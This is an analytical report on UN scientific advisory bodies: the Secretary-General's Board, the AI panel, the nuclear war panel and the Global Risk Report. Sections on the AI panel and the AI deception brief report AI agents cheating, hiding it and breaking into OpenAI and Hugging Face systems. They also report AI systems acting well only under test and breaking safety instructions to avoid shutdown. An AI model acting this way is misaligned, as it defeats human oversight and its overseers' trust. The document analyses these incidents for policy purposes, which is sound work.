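In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board listed 14 members. Seven were outside scholars, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the neuroscientist Thomas Südhof, the ecologist Sandra Díaz and the law professor Thuli Madonsela. The other seven held UN posts, such as chief scientist of the World Health Organization (WHO) or technology envoy to the Secretary-General. Eleven network institutions, including the International Science Council and the Global Young Academy, supply further experts. The Board says the institutions represent more than 100,000 working scientists, while the UN MPTF Office, which administers its funds, says over 200,000. Only 192 people contributed to the Board's latest horizon scan.

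The Board's terms of reference (United Nations, 2025) require members to serve unpaid and in a personal capacity, declare conflicts of interest and keep discussions confidential. Two co-chairs, who serve for a year at a time, set priorities with the Secretary-General. The full Board must meet in person at least once a year. Its job is to give rapid advice, brief UN leaders on new trends and, at the Secretary-General's direction, cover important subjects that no other part of the UN deals with.

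The Board's terms give it no power to instruct a UN agency, spend money to address a danger or put a proposal to a vote of member states. The United Nations' *Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme* (2025), the project document for the Board's staff and research, names UN leaders and officials as the primary beneficiaries and says member states "may also benefit" if the Board briefs them.

This arrangement should make the advice relevant to the Secretary-General, who helps choose the subjects, and the members' reputations make it credible. The advice has much less legitimacy among governments, which neither nominate the members nor approve the text. This matters a good deal when the Board calls for international rules, as it has on several technologies, though it hardly matters when the advice stays inside UN offices.

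### The board that Guterres closed

Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, launched an earlier scientific advisory board in 2014. The idea came from a 2012 UN panel on sustainability, which wanted a "major global scientific initiative" to connect policy and science (IISD). The board had 26 scientists, according to TWAS (2016), an academy for science in developing countries. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, provided the secretariat from Paris. The board met five times, wrote policy papers and surveyed experts on the main scientific concerns for the planet's future.

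The board presented its final report in September 2016. It wanted every country to spend at least 1 per cent of its national income on research, and the most advanced countries at least 3 per cent. At the time, only 12 countries spent more than 2.5 per cent. The board also wanted the UN to help collect data of all kinds and oversee its quality. It urged political leaders to give science more weight, noting that nearly 25 years had passed between scientists' first warnings about climate change and the Paris Agreement. Most of this required action by national governments, whose research budgets the Secretary-General does not control. He did have the power to act on one recommendation, which was to set up a contact point in his own office and a well-resourced secretariat to continue the board's work (IISD, 2016).

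Ban left office three months later. Research Professional News (2017) reported that Guterres disbanded the board in 2017 after almost a year of uncertainty. His spokesman said Guterres would explore a new panel that reflected his own priorities, but the new board was not created until six years later.

In the project document for the current board, the United Nations blamed the old board's Paris secretariat for cutting it off from daily decisions in New York, where it could reach the leadership only through an annual report and a yearly retreat. The document also criticised the old board for relying on the knowledge of its 26 members. The current secretariat therefore sits in the Secretary-General's office, within the team that supports senior decision-making, much as the old board had recommended. The network institutions are meant to fill gaps in the current members' expertise.

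Moving the staff to New York improved access, but the Board still depends on the Secretary-General's interest. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor can close or reshape the Board as easily as Guterres closed Ban's. The ozone panels are much more secure because the Montreal Protocol requires governments to convene them.

### How the Board makes a science brief

The Board's main product is the science brief, a short paper on one technology or danger. It published nine in 2025 and three more by August 2026, on mirror life, AI deception and tipping points in the Earth's climate and ecosystems.

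Members decide which topics to prioritize based on the Secretary-General's advice, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications*, and the staff also take requests from other UN leaders. Members and network representatives chose the topics for the latest round at their retreat in September 2025.

The staff then invite specialists to a roundtable. Finding a sufficiently varied group has been difficult, and the secretariat has sought help from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, and McMaster University in Canada. For several briefs, research units in Brazil, Colombia and Uganda have also prepared an evidence synthesis (a structured search for relevant studies and a summary of their findings). These syntheses make it harder for a few invited experts to steer the conclusions, but they are still a pilot project.

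Researchers at United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research institute, write the draft. The Secretary-General's office then arranges a "risk review", which includes peer review by the network institutions. Most reviewers therefore come from the group that helped choose and inform the brief, and the office that receives the advice also vets it before publication. The IPCC's open review is far slower, but critics can take part without an invitation.

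Finally, the staff publish the brief online, translate it into the UN's six official languages and send it to Resident Coordinators, the officials who lead the UN's work in individual countries. Some briefs also lead to a meeting with senior officials. The UN's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* for 2025 mentions one dedicated briefing for the Secretary-General, on neurotechnology and synthetic biology, and none on that year's other seven subjects.

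The process can be quick. The staff had begun work on briefs on mirror life and AI deception by the end of 2025, and both came out in March 2026. If the Board chose these topics at its September retreat, each brief took about six months from selection to publication.

### The brief on mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. Chemists can already make some reversed molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and the immune system often overlooks, so they could be useful as drugs. Mirror life would be an organism made entirely of reversed molecules and able to reproduce. Immune systems and natural predators evolved to deal with ordinary molecules, so they might not stop it.

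In *Mirror Life*, published on 9 March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the risks of mirror molecules low but those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", because such an organism could spread through people or the environment and in some scenarios threaten humanity with catastrophe. Nobody has made one, and the Board notes that it is widely expected to be at least a decade away. But laboratories have already built several of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and further progress would make the remaining work cheaper and easier for more people to attempt.

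The Board calls for international action well before mirror life becomes possible. It suggests a dedicated global forum to define "red lines", strengthen safety and monitoring, and agree on responsible policies. Its summary does not name a body to convene the forum, a date or a source of funding, so officials who agree with the proposal have no clear first step.

In questions and answers published on 5 February 2026, a month before the brief, WHO (2026) reported a more specific proposal from some scientists, who would set the limit at building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. A rule about mirror ribosomes would be much better than one about "mirror life", because a laboratory would probably need a mirror ribosome long before it had a living mirror organism, and inspectors could tell whether somebody had built one.

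A group of researchers that included Nobel laureates had warned of the danger in 2024, before the Board did. The Board could add the authority of a UN body and a direct route to the Secretary-General.

Some specialists doubt that the alarm is useful. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a Geneva debate by GESDA, a foundation in the Board's network, reports that most experts think mirror organisms are one to three decades away and stresses that they may never be built. Public fear could also harm promising work on mirror molecules. GESDA adds that philanthropies concerned with existential risk have backed much of the recent campaign, which raises the question of who sets the agenda.

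The Board distinguishes molecules from organisms, which largely answers the worry about useful research. The question about funding is fair, but it concerns legitimacy, not the biology. It is reasonable to give early advice on a danger that is ten to thirty years away and could be irreversible, especially while few companies or laboratories have a stake in the forbidden product. In the same debate, Gérard Escher of GESDA argued for narrow red lines rather than sweeping frameworks, which seems the best way to meet both sides' concerns.

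Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of the UNU centre that drafts the briefs, told the meeting that governments had known about climate change for thirty years. He said the problem was "policy lag", not anticipation. If he is right, proposing something that a particular body could adopt at its next meeting will achieve more than describing the danger again.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *AI Deception*, published ten days after the mirror life brief, concerns a danger that is already present. The Board describes AI systems that mislead people about their knowledge, intentions or abilities, for example by hiding what they can do or behaving well only during tests. It warns that detection tools are not keeping up, and calls for stronger international cooperation, shared standards for evaluating systems and earlier action. Governments and AI companies could at least start writing shared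 standards now, but the summary again assigns the recommended work to broad groups rather than to particular institutions.

### The 2026 horizon scan

Each of the Board's briefs covers one subject. The Board also runs a yearly horizon scan to decide what deserves attention next. *Horizon Scanning 2026* (January 2026) draws on 192 scientists and technologists and considers where science and technology are most likely to affect the UN's work over the next 12 months and the next five years.

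At least part of the input came from a ten-minute online questionnaire, according to *SAB 2026 Horizon Survey*, a notice circulated by the Global Young Academy, one of the network's institutions. A short questionnaire can gather views from many fields and countries with little effort, but it is less suited to finding obscure early signs, which usually take longer than ten minutes to explain.

The main findings are that AI is changing from separate tools into infrastructure that governments, health services and researchers depend on, that weak governance is the largest source of risk, and that science and technology remain essential to the UN's goals on climate, food and health. Weak governance here includes slow regulation, unequal access, misuse of data and declining trust. Respondents also wanted the UN to lead in five areas, including global norms and scientific capacity in poorer countries.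 They were recruited through institutions that work with the UN, so they may favour a larger role for it than other scientists would.

The Board states that the scan "is not predictive" and is meant to raise awareness and support preparation. That is a normal position in foresight, but a judgement about where technology is "most likely" to matter within 12 months is a kind of forecast. The published messages name no event, date or probability, so nobody will be able to check in January 2027 whether the 192 experts were right. The messages also describe trends that most senior officials would already have known about in January 2026. Those officials would have learned more from a list of ten specific developments, each with a rough probability, and the Board could have learned from its mistakes.

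The previous year's scan was shared only within the UN. The staff presented it in April 2025 to the Senior Management Group, the Secretary-General's committee of top officials. The programme was originally planned to produce two scans a year but now produces one.

### Money and performance targets

The Board has a staff and research budget of $2.14 million for a programme that runs until the end of 2027. Over the three and a half years planned in the project document, that is about $600,000 a year. UNU receives $1.27 million, mainly for research, and most of the rest goes to the UN's project services office for operational support.

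Donors have covered only part of the budget. The progress report for 2025 lists $1 million from Fondazione Compagnia di San Paolo, an Italian foundation, and $200,000 from Quebec's research fund. The same page gives total contributions of $1,091,291, about half the budget, without explaining why the total is less than the sum of those two amounts. The staff named securing lasting funding as one of their main problems that year.

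Measured against its own targets, the programme did well:

| Aim | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 6 science briefs | 9 |
| Scanning | 20 experts consulted | No number given |
| Scanning | 9 briefs sent to Resident Coordinators | 9 |
| Coordination | 4 meetings of UN chief scientists | "Quarterly" meetings in one passage, "a meeting" in others |
| Connection | 24 connections between network institutions and UN country teams | 26 |
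| Connection | 2 briefings for French-speaking country teams | 2 |
| Connection | 6 briefs on the website | 9 |

The same nine briefs count three times, for being written, sent out and published online. The chief scientists probably met once, since the column explaining departures from the target also refers to a single meeting, "subject to availability". If so, the programme missed its target for these meetings, which depended more than its other targets on busy officials making time.

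None of the seven targets measures what anyone did with the advice, so staff could meet them all in a year when no senior official read a brief. The project document had set a more demanding aim, "decisions and policies that reflect the best available scientific evidence", but the matching indicator in the progress report is the "availability" of advice to decision-makers. Staff presumably chose this indicator because availability is easy to count and under their control.

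In *Governing with Evidence*, a UNU study of how the UN uses science, Day, Dunton and Hamel (2026) report that UN science advisers described scientific expertise as concentrated at headquarters and largely missing from the UN's work in individual countries. The twenty-six new connections might help with that, but the progress report gives no examples of them, and a connection could be anything from one email to a lasting partnership.

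Nobody outside the programme appears to have checked the results. The staff reported on the form that neither an assessment nor a mid-term evaluation had taken place. Under the project document, a steering committee made up of the three UN organisations that run the programme is responsible for measuring the Board's performance. Donors may attend as observers.

### Looking for a decision that changed

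The Board's published record does not identify any decision that was changed because of a brief. The United Nations progress report states that UN leaders and Resident Coordinators "used the Board's products" to inform policy and programmes, but it does not name any of these policies, programmes or officials.

This is weaker evidence of failure than it would be for the ozone panels, which advise public meetings that adopt public decisions. The Board's discussions are confidential, and a Secretary-General may change a speech, a budget request or a private conversation with a president without telling anyone why. The first of the current briefs also dates only from January 2025, and assessments can be slow to affect policy. Still, the staff probably had no success to report, since they were writing to donors, had good reason to mention one and could have done so without breaking a confidence.

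The clearest known use of the mirror life brief is outside the UN. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, the web page of a group preparing policy recommendations, quotes the Board's conclusion that creating mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". The group's members include Südhof, who sits on the Board, and one of the group's co-chairs comes from the InterAcademy Partnership, a network institution. The citation shows that the brief gave people who were already worried a respected source to quote, but not that it persuaded anyone new.

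This is common among the UN's science advisory bodies. Day and colleagues found that most have little capacity to track what happens to their advice, and that the UN has no common method for doing so. Some organisations count citations in policy documents, but officials often cite a report to support a decision they had already made. They recommend combining citation counts with a closer reading of policy documents and with ordinary programme evaluations.

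A simpler record would help the Board more, because its main audience is small. For each brief, the staff could write down which official wanted it, what choice that official faced and what he or she planned to do before reading it, then ask the official again a year later. The answers would be about decisions, though they might be flattering or vague.

Without such a record, the Board may never be able to show that it made a difference, even where it did. If governments created a forum on mirror life in 2028, for example, others could also claim the credit. Researchers warned of the danger in 2024, WHO published its own account a month before the brief, and the Carnegie group was working on detailed recommendations. The dates alone would not show who deserved the credit.

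## The UN's scientific panels on AI and on the effects of nuclear war

The Secretary-General's board mainly serves one official, whose successor can close it. The General Assembly has created two scientific panels that report to all 193 member states. One assesses non-military artificial intelligence (AI), and the other is studying how a nuclear war would affect people, the climate and food supplies. The United States objected to the AI panel, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to the nuclear one.

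### How governments set up the AI panel

In October 2023 Guterres appointed a group of advisers on AI. A year later they recommended that the UN create a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI. Governments accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Governments took almost another year to settle the details, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

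The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates, considers governments' nominations and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also joined the Secretary-General's board, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

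Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. This time the United States asked for a vote. On 12 February 2026, 117 states approved the list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped run a state-owned bank. American allies in Europe and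 Asia voted in favour, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic.

Governments appoint the Panel's members but have no say over its texts. The Panel publishes what its members broadly agree on, and no member has to endorse every point. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have given governments much more control. A council of states could have rewritten passages of the yearly report by a two-thirds majority and would have had to approve the final text.

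The Assembly barred the Panel from covering military uses of AI and required its reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The co-chairs defend the second limit as a way to keep the work from becoming politicised, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The Assembly also provided no new money. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, supported the first report.

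The Panel must present its report each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. Two governments chair it and write a summary of the discussion. The Panel's findings come closest to a formal decision in 2027, when the chairs must also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

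### What the Panel found in its first report

The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They divided the subject into seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, social systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
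- culture, individual wellbeing and child safety
- management, governance and reliability.

The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. Its evidence on capabilities comes largely from standard tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The report also cites research showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, AI systems will handle tasks roughly three to six times as long by the time the next yearly report appears in May 2027.

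Safeguards lag partly because outsiders can check little. AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems and largely decide which results to share with governments. The systems can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and in laboratory experiments some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes of ethics, but found that few come with any measurement of whether they work.

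The members gave benefits about as much space as dangers. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the screening prevented blindness because clinics were already there to treat patients who needed it. The Panel also stressed how few countries can judge such systems for themselves. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI computing clusters and China has 15 per cent. A free, independent assessment is most useful to the 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

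The report is weak as foresight. It sorts future developments into short, medium and long term but gives no dates or probabilities. Its short-term list includes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) beginning to do real work, which they were already doing. The panel's members were franker about what they do not know, and listed several questions that science cannot yet answer confidently, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how much it would help someone trying to start a pandemic.

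### Evidence that may come too late

The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but may have lost the chance to act by the time they have it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the Panel cites, makes the same point. David Collingridge described the same underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He observed that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, too much depends on the technology for them to change it easily.

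AI makes the problem worse because it develops so fast. A careful study of how a system affects its users can take a year or more, and by then the company has usually replaced the system. If governments wait for more evidence, much of it will therefore be about products that nobody uses any longer. Acting early is also risky, because a government may ban something harmless or write a rule for chatbots just as companies turn to agents.

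The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests responding with tests that researchers keep making harder, methods for examining what happens inside a system, and monitoring after release, including public records of incidents. All three would bring evidence sooner. Governments would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to justify a costly rule, and the Panel is not allowed to recommend an answer.

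The ozone treaty dealt with a similar problem by combining moderate early cuts with regular assessments and a power to tighten the limits. The AI panel provides regular assessments, but governments have not agreed on any limits to tighten.

### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks went beyond the limits set for them. They cheated, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the computer systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel made this incident the subject of its first thematic brief, a type of short paper it can publish between its yearly reports.

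The members used disclosures from both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They published the brief on 21 September, less than three months after the activity ended, while world leaders were gathering in New York. By comparison, the Secretary-General's board probably took about six months to write its brief on mirror life, and the IPCC takes at least five years to complete an assessment. To save time, the Panel released the text as an "advance unedited version" that it may still correct.

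Researchers had long argued that humans could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), all three conditions were present in this incident. The Panel's first lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its second lesson is more worrying. Agents trained with today's methods may pursue aims that nobody gave them, break safety instructions they have understood and hide what they did. More capable agents would be better at all of this, so stopping these agents does not show that people could stop their successors.

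The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. That was sensible, because a single incident can show that something is possible but not how often to expect it. The Panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that no company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It therefore describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with failures, for instance by reporting and sharing them, and leaves the choice to governments.

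Bengio warned of the general danger at a public discussion on 20 February 2026, three months before the incident began. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he said a key new risk was the rapid rise of agents that work for long periods, use the internet and passwords, and interact with one another. The Panel's July report also warned that agents were already breaking instructions. Neither warning gave a probability, and there is no sign that either led anyone to improve security in time.

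In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel blamed the software for a company's failings. In their view, the agents behaved as anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They object to language that suggests human motives, such as saying that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward. They would rather make companies legally liable, which requires no agreement on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

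The Panel had anticipated part of this criticism, explaining in its brief that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. The critics' account of why the agents misbehaved is also close to what AI researchers mean by misalignment, so the two sides disagree more about the remedy than the cause. Tucker and colleagues are right that liability would give companies a reason to be careful now. But liability works badly, as the Panel pointed out, when the damage is too large for any company to pay for, and a body concerned with global risks most needs to prevent damage of that kind.

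### How the Panel differs from the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which began earlier and covers some of the same topics. The British government commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to the report.

| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A General Assembly resolution | A British commission after a summit |
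| Subject | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses | Risks and safety of the most advanced general-purpose AI |
| Authors | 40 members whom the Assembly appointed | Bengio as chair, with a team of more than 100 experts |
| Outside advice | Members may consult experts; governments do not review drafts | An international panel advises the chair; companies and civil society groups review drafts |
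| Speed | First report within four months of the first meeting, then yearly, with briefs in between | Interim version in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |

The safety report covers the technical evidence in more depth, and the Panel relied on it for several findings. A minister whose country builds no advanced AI may learn more from the Panel, which also covers farming, schools and the languages that AI systems handle badly. In Tigrinya, for example, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

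The Panel's main advantage is legitimacy. A government that had no part in commissioning the safety report can dismiss it more easily than a report by people the Assembly appointed. The shared leadership reduces that advantage a little. When both reports warn about AI agents, the warnings are not fully independent, and critics of Bengio's views have reason to distrust both.

### Balancing science and politics

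Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he argues that a scientific panel loses scientific credibility if governments control it and political legitimacy if it ignores them. The IPCC balances the two by letting governments shape the questions and approve the summaries, but governments gave themselves neither role in the AI panel.

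Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to guide the Panel's administration and have more say over its members. Richer countries rejected any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping out the big technology companies, but four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Governments also distrusted the UN's agencies, which compete for money and for control of AI policy, so they limited UN staff to support work. Because governments could not agree on detailed principles, they passed a vague resolution that did not explain how the Panel would get its rules of procedure.

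The strongest argument against closer supervision is that it would prevent the Panel from doing its job. Governments in the IPCC have argued for more than a year over when to publish the next reports. In a similar body for AI, any government that disliked the Panel could delay its work, and the Panel's findings would be out of date before delegates approved them. The ozone assessments also show that governments will act on a summary that scientists have agreed among themselves.

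That reply does not address the missing rules, which are the stronger part of Oweke's case. On the day of the appointments, the British representative asked the new members to agree and publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement. The preliminary report describes how often they met, but not how they resolved disputes or what they did about members with a financial interest in a finding. It lists members by country but omits their employers. Tech Policy Press's *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that the Panel has not shown it is independent of either industry or states. Publishing a few pages of rules and a register of interests would address much of this criticism without giving any government a veto.

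### Whether the Panel's definition hides human responsibility

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the Panel's definition of AI and traces its wording through earlier documents. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and that people design to work with some autonomy. In 2023 it dropped the references to human-defined objectives and to design. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design. The Panel removed it and described AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning who builds them or sets their aims.

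Salvaggio fears that this wording will spread into laws, and that officials who think of AI as something that learns from "experience" will overlook the companies that chose its training data. He adds that warnings about powerful, uncontrollable AI benefit the industry by advertising its products.

However, the definition is only one paragraph, and the rest of the report assigns responsibility quite clearly. The Panel calls design and deployment decisions the main drivers of harm, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes with approval. It also notes that private companies make many of the important decisions about safeguards and release, and it calls for rules on liability. There is also a technical reason to avoid the phrase "human-defined objectives". Developers train modern systems on examples and rewards, and a system may learn to pursue objectives they did not intend, as OpenAI's agents did.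 A law that covered only objectives chosen by humans might miss the most dangerous cases. The Panel could still meet the objection in its next report by adding that people design, train and deploy these systems.

### The Geneva Dialogue and afterwards

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the 58-page report came out. Few delegations had probably had time to study the report, let alone consult their ministries about it. Guterres had told governments "do not wait" at the launch, UN News (2026) reported, and in Geneva he asked them to concentrate on safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Participants stressed that scientific cooperation should be the basis for dealing with problems of trust and unequal access, according to IISD (2026). They could do little more than state such views, because the resolution created the Dialogue for discussion.

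The September brief reached a more powerful audience, the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Two days after the brief's publication, the Council met to discuss AI and international security, and Bengio attended.

The Panel's first full yearly report is due at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether to continue the Panel. So far governments have listened to the Panel, questioned it and arranged further talks. It would be unfair to expect a policy change within five months, since the ozone panels took about a year to produce one even with the support of a treaty.

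### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on nuclear war through resolution 79/238. The panel must examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, locally and worldwide, over periods from days to decades. Its subjects include climate, radiation, health, farming and the world economy, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. It will report once, in 2027.

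Ireland and New Zealand introduced the resolution for a coalition of 48 countries, according to *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations*, from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. China voted in favour, and the other five nuclear-armed states, including the United States, abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that France and the United Kingdom tried to persuade fellow members of NATO, the Western military alliance, to oppose it. No other NATO member voted against it, and according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, eight were among the 144 states in favour.

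British officials argued that no new panel was needed because the terrible consequences of nuclear war are already well known. This is true of blast, burns and radiation, but experts disagree widely about the effects on climate, which could kill far more people, so an independent review is useful. If enough soot from burning cities rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it could block sunlight for years, cool the Earth's surface and ruin harvests around the world. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the resulting famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, had modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan in 2018 and found that little soot would rise high enough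 to matter.

The opponents may also have had a reason they did not emphasise. All three rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation for their security, and an official UN report on worldwide famine would help those who want to ban nuclear weapons. The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* quotes the deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, as hoping to influence nuclear states by showing "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". His experience gives him great moral authority, but he stated a conclusion before the panel had done its research, and governments that dislike the result will point this out.

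Guterres announced the 21 members in July 2025, after nominations from governments and a public call. They include specialists in radiation, climate, agriculture, medicine and economics. The members chose Ana María Cetto as chair, and she briefed the Assembly's disarmament committee on their progress that October (Cetto, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, 2025). They planned to work in seven groups and meet every three months. The UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* requires scientific peer review and provides for up to ten days a year of consultations with outside experts in 2025 and 2026. On 30 April 2026, the panel heard from governments and campaigners during a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in New York, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The panel has not yet published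 any findings.

### What the 1988 study achieved

According to the United Nations, it last carried out a broad study of this kind in 1988. Five years earlier, American scientists had published the first detailed calculations of a "nuclear winter", and the Assembly asked for an expert review. In the *Study on the Climatic and Other Global Effects of Nuclear War*, the experts concluded that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of disrupting the environment worldwide, and that the remaining uncertainties were unlikely to overturn this. They expected the indirect effects, above all the collapse of farming and food trade, to threaten more people than the explosions and to cause starvation even in countries far from the fighting.

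The finding was strong and the question mattered to every government, but it is hard to find a decision that it changed. The Assembly commended the study to governments and asked that it be distributed widely. The United States and the Soviet Union had already signed a treaty in December 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and the number of nuclear warheads worldwide had been falling since about 1986. The easing and then the end of the Cold War explain the later cuts better than a UN document does.

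Earlier research on nuclear winter may have had more influence than the UN study. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said in 2000 that models by Russian and American scientists had strongly motivated him to act. Those scientists reached him years before the UN study appeared, partly through Soviet colleagues he trusted. By then, the leaders who could use its conclusions had already made up their minds.

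### When powerful states object

Neither set of objections stopped the work, because no government has a veto in the General Assembly. The objectors could vote against a panel and lobby their allies, but in both cases most of the allies who voted did not join them. Scientists from the objecting countries can also take part. Two Americans sit on the AI panel, since its members do not represent their governments.

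Objections matter more once a report is finished, and the AI panel is much better placed than the nuclear panel to withstand them. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, so its opposition makes worldwide rules unlikely for now. But other governments can act on the findings, because American companies want to sell to their citizens and must obey local law to do so. The European Union already regulates AI systems on its market. Governments without that bargaining power can use the reports to decide which systems to buy for their hospitals and schools.

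Only the nine states with nuclear weapons can reduce the number of warheads or change the plans for using them, and eight of the nine declined to support the study. Nuclear-armed states also keep their targets secret, so the panel has to base its calculations on assumed wars, and a government that dislikes the results can say that its real plans are different. Other states can at most prepare for the consequences, for example by storing food or planning which crops to grow in a colder climate. The 1988 experts had already warned these states that they would go hungry in a war they took no part in. A new report with estimates of how much food each region would lose, and for how long, would help them plan.

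Neither panel can examine whether using AI in the systems that detect an attack or control nuclear weapons makes a nuclear war more likely. The General Assembly barred the AI panel from military subjects and asked the nuclear panel to study only the effects of a nuclear war.

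## The UN Global Risk Report

The scientific panels on AI and nuclear war each examine one danger, but governments must also decide which dangers to deal with first. The UN Global Risk Report, which Guterres proposed in 2021, compares 28 of them. His office published the first edition in July 2025 and the second in September 2026.

Both editions are based on a risk perception survey, in which people rate how likely, severe or near they think listed risks are. Unlike an IPCC assessment, the Global Risk Report records what officials, campaigners, business people and academics believe, so its rankings can change even when the risks themselves have not.

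### Choosing the risks and the respondents

UN staff drew over 100 candidate risks from more than 40 existing risk reports. Researchers at the University of Denver defined each risk, reviewed the literature on it, estimated how likely it was by 2050 and considered its effects. The United Nations kept risks that had a "non-negligible probability" and would seriously harm both people and ecosystems. More than 20 specialists from UN agencies and regional commissions reviewed the shortlist, and by February 2024 they had settled on 28 risks in five categories: societal, technological, economic, environmental and political.

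The UN's definitions make some of these risks hard to rate. The definition of "weapons of mass destruction" lists types of weapon, so respondents had to guess whether to rate the weapons' existence, spread or use. "Biorisks" covers disease outbreaks of every origin and overlaps with "new pandemic". The entry on AI gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples of harm but leaves out the loss of human control that most worries the UN's AI panel. Two people who gave AI the same score may have had different dangers in mind.

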